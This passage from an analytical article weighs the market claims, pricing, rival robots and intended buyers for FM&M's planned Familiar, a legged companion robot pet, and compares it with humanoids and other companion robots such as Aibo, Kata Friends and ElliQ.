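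Angle described the same $5 trillion to Business Insider as "market value" that companies would create, which is a different measure. Asplund's headline gives $5 trillion per year for home robots, which over two decades would be 20 times Angle's figure. Angle gave no source for the total or the even split in either interview. TechFirst notes that people in the industry often quote about $5 trillion and that its author has heard higher figures, though repeating the number doesn't make it more reliable.

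A market of $2.5 trillion over 20 years would average $125 billion a year. If each customer paid $1,200 a year, the cost of IEEE Spectrum's dog, it would need about 104 million paying customers at any one time, twice the number of home robots iRobot has ever sold. The market would include other products too, and FM&M hopes to license its AI to other companies, but the Familiar could capture only a tiny part of the market without extraordinary sales.

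Angle's best support for the idea that people will pay for a Familiar is that they already "spend a lot trying to find joy and companionship". But spending $1,200 a year on a dog doesn't show that someone would spend as much on a robot. A better estimate would start from what people have paid for companion robots and how long they kept paying.

If 200,000 guardians paid $50 a month, FM&M would take in $120 million a year from subscriptions. That could support a healthy company even if the $2.5 trillion figure is wrong, provided the robots were cheap enough to make and maintain.

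### Are humanoids rivals?

Angle objects to humanoids in the home mainly because their shape leads people to expect too much. He told Koetsier that they may have a place there, but as "a second step", after simpler robots have shown what people will accept. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot with him, has been harsher, calling the idea of humanoid assistants "pure fantasy thinking", according to Fortune.

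Price is a more immediate obstacle. 1X, one of the best-known makers, offers its humanoid, NEO, for $20,000 or $499 a month. Five years at the monthly rate would cost almost $30,000, about five times IEEE Spectrum's figure for a dog. Asplund describes NEO as slow at chores, and Fortune wrote in an early 2026 headline that a $20,000 humanoid "still needs help". Robots with fewer abilities are cheaper. Morgan (2026) reported in *Forget the LG CLOiD* that Weave Robotics was taking pre-orders in July 2026 for Isaac 1, an $8,000 robot that folds laundry.

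The number of humanoids working in ordinary homes by the end of 2026 is unclear. Pre-orders are evidence of demand, but they don't show whether the robots can do housework once delivered.

Some humanoids are aimed at the market Angle wants. In November 2026 the Las Vegas company Realbotix opened pre-orders for four tabletop robots with human faces, named Aria, Mila, Dave and Amar. Thompson (2026), in *Americans can now order a US-made tabletop humanoid for under $12,000*, describes them as essentially armless torsos, a design the company chose because whole walking humanoids cost more. They require a subscription for interaction, and Realbotix presents them as an answer to loneliness, according to MATR's *US-Made Tabletop Humanoid Robots Now Available for Pre-Order for under $12,000* (2026). Realbotix plans to ship a limited number in 2027, the year the Familiar is due.

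Koetsier (2026), in *Robots*, describes the Realbotix approach as a humanoid that becomes a friend instead of doing the laundry. This undermines Angle's division between humanoids that work and Familiars that care. But Angle thinks people don't want a talking torso on a table, so if both robots reach buyers in 2027, their sales will be a useful test of his theory.

The longer-term danger for FM&M is a humanoid that does chores well. Its maker could add companionship through software, but FM&M couldn't add chores to the Familiar because it has no hands. The Familiar would still be softer and probably much cheaper. Angle told Crowe that people will want humanoids "to be familiar" and not uncanny, so if humanoids succeed, FM&M could sell their makers the AI for that.

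### Other companion robots in 2026

FM&M is entering a market with many other companion robots. The table compares the Familiar with four that people can already buy or order.

| Robot | Price | Movement | Talks? | Subscription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Not announced | Walks on four legs | No | Planned |
| Sony Aibo | $1,500 to $3,000, according to Salon | Walks on four legs | No | Needed for learning |
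| SwitchBot Kata Friends | $699 in the US | Rolls on wheels | Yes | Needed for core features |
| ElliQ | Paid for by subscription | Stays on a table | Yes | Yes |
| Realbotix tabletop models | Under $12,000 | Stay on a table | Yes | Yes |

Kata Friends is the closest to what FM&M has promised. It has fur, wiggling ears and touch sensors, and SwitchBot says it greets people at the door, recognizes each member of the family and comes over quietly when they are sad. Davis says it roams for about three hours on a charge, and it returns to its dock on its own.

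Two owners' reviews on SwitchBot's website suggest that the on-device AI does less well. One wrote that in 20 days the robot had never recognized her as the same person. The other said it kept talking about two cats she didn't own, however often she told it to forget them. Two reviews are not a fair sample, and both owners liked the robot. But their complaints are about face recognition and memory, which FM&M is relying on to make the Familiar more than a toy.

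Other companies are working on similar ideas. Lovot, a wheeled Japanese robot, is built for hugging, and Casio's Moflin is a small furry robot that responds to stroking but doesn't walk. Cocomo, which the startup Ludens AI showed in January 2026, follows its owner on wheels and keeps its shell at about 37°C so that it doesn't feel cold. Frequent touching can warm it to 39°C, according to TechNode (2026). OKA Technology of Singapore unveiled Mori in October. It reacts to people like a pet, according to *Mori might be the cutest AI companion robot yet* (Mangalam, 2026).

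OlloBot's OlloNi SS1 is 65 centimetres tall and has googly eyes and a screen for a mouth. T3's *Are cyber pets the solution to modern living?* (2026), an article that OlloBot paid for, says the robot reads faces and voices and offers comfort without waiting for a command. OlloBot (2026) announced that it planned to launch the robot on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter before showing it in Berlin in September.

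Angle told Business Insider that he had seen "almost zero" robots for human connection take advantage of touch or of moving around people's space. That claim was already hard to defend in May, since Lovot had been doing both for years and Cocomo was designed to do both too. Most of these rivals lack legs, which let the Familiar go for a walk outdoors and pat someone with a paw but need more motors and maintenance than wheels. Indoors, a cheaper wheeled robot could reach most of the same places on a single floor.

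Simpler robots will compete on price. Mirumi, a furry robot that clips onto a bag, is expected to retail for $150. Microduck, a robot duck, went on pre-order for $399 in August, as Tate (2026) reported in *Hugging Face and Pollen Robotics open pre-orders for the $399 Microduck*. Neither offers what FM&M promises, but they may be enough for someone who just wants a cute machine. Mirumi also shows that early price estimates can be too low. Its maker first expected to charge about $70, according to *Mirumi the furry companion robot is now available on Kickstarter*.

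Angle blamed regulators for iRobot's bankruptcy, but according to a December 2025 Fortune headline, he also named Chinese competition as the biggest reason the company failed. He told Semafor that existing companion robots have helped make the field respectable, and that iRobot had kept a significant lead for 17 years. FM&M will start without such a lead, and its competitors are already getting customer complaints and can fix their robots before the Familiar goes on sale.

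### Who is supposed to buy it?

According to Business Insider, FM&M will first market the Familiar to older adults who would enjoy a pet but don't want the work of caring for one, and to people who want help with their well-being. *Roomba Inventor Now Wants You to Own an AI Robot Pet* reports that the company's website also recommends it to people who want a pet but can't own one. Renfrew told BBC Science Focus that the robot is for the general public, though certain groups had shown "particularly strong interest".

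FM&M has not published a survey, a waiting list or a number of orders to support this. Enthusiasm before a price is set is weak evidence of demand, because people who love animals may enjoy meeting a robot without wanting to pay for one every month. Salon asked why someone who could adopt a shelter animal would choose a Familiar, and why someone who couldn't would choose it over MetaCat, a simpler robot that is also pleasant to touch. FM&M would answer that a simple robot can't coach anyone, so demand may depend on whether people want coaching from a furry machine.

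Older adults may be the best market, but they also raise the hardest practical questions. Angle told Koetsier that, besides activity monitoring, the same body could later support medication reminders. A Familiar could lead someone to the medicine cabinet at eight o'clock, but it can't speak to tell them which pill to take or grip the box to hand it to them. A phone app or a relative would have to do the rest. A family or public agency might still pay for a Familiar if it helped an older person live at home for longer, but FM&M would have to prove that benefit.

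Angle has suggested that the robot could help parents by calling everyone to dinner or keeping a child company. A family would compare it with a $699 Kata Friends or a real dog, and might want it to survive rougher handling than an older person would give it. IEEE Spectrum reports that Angle sees elder care and "parental support" as specialized uses to develop from the first robot, so early buyers may get few features designed for either.

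FM&M could measure demand before it builds many robots by publishing the full price, including the subscription, and taking deposits of perhaps $100. The number of deposits would be better evidence than a survey. But deposits can't show whether buyers will still want the robot after the novelty has gone, so the company should also report how many renew their subscriptions after the first year.
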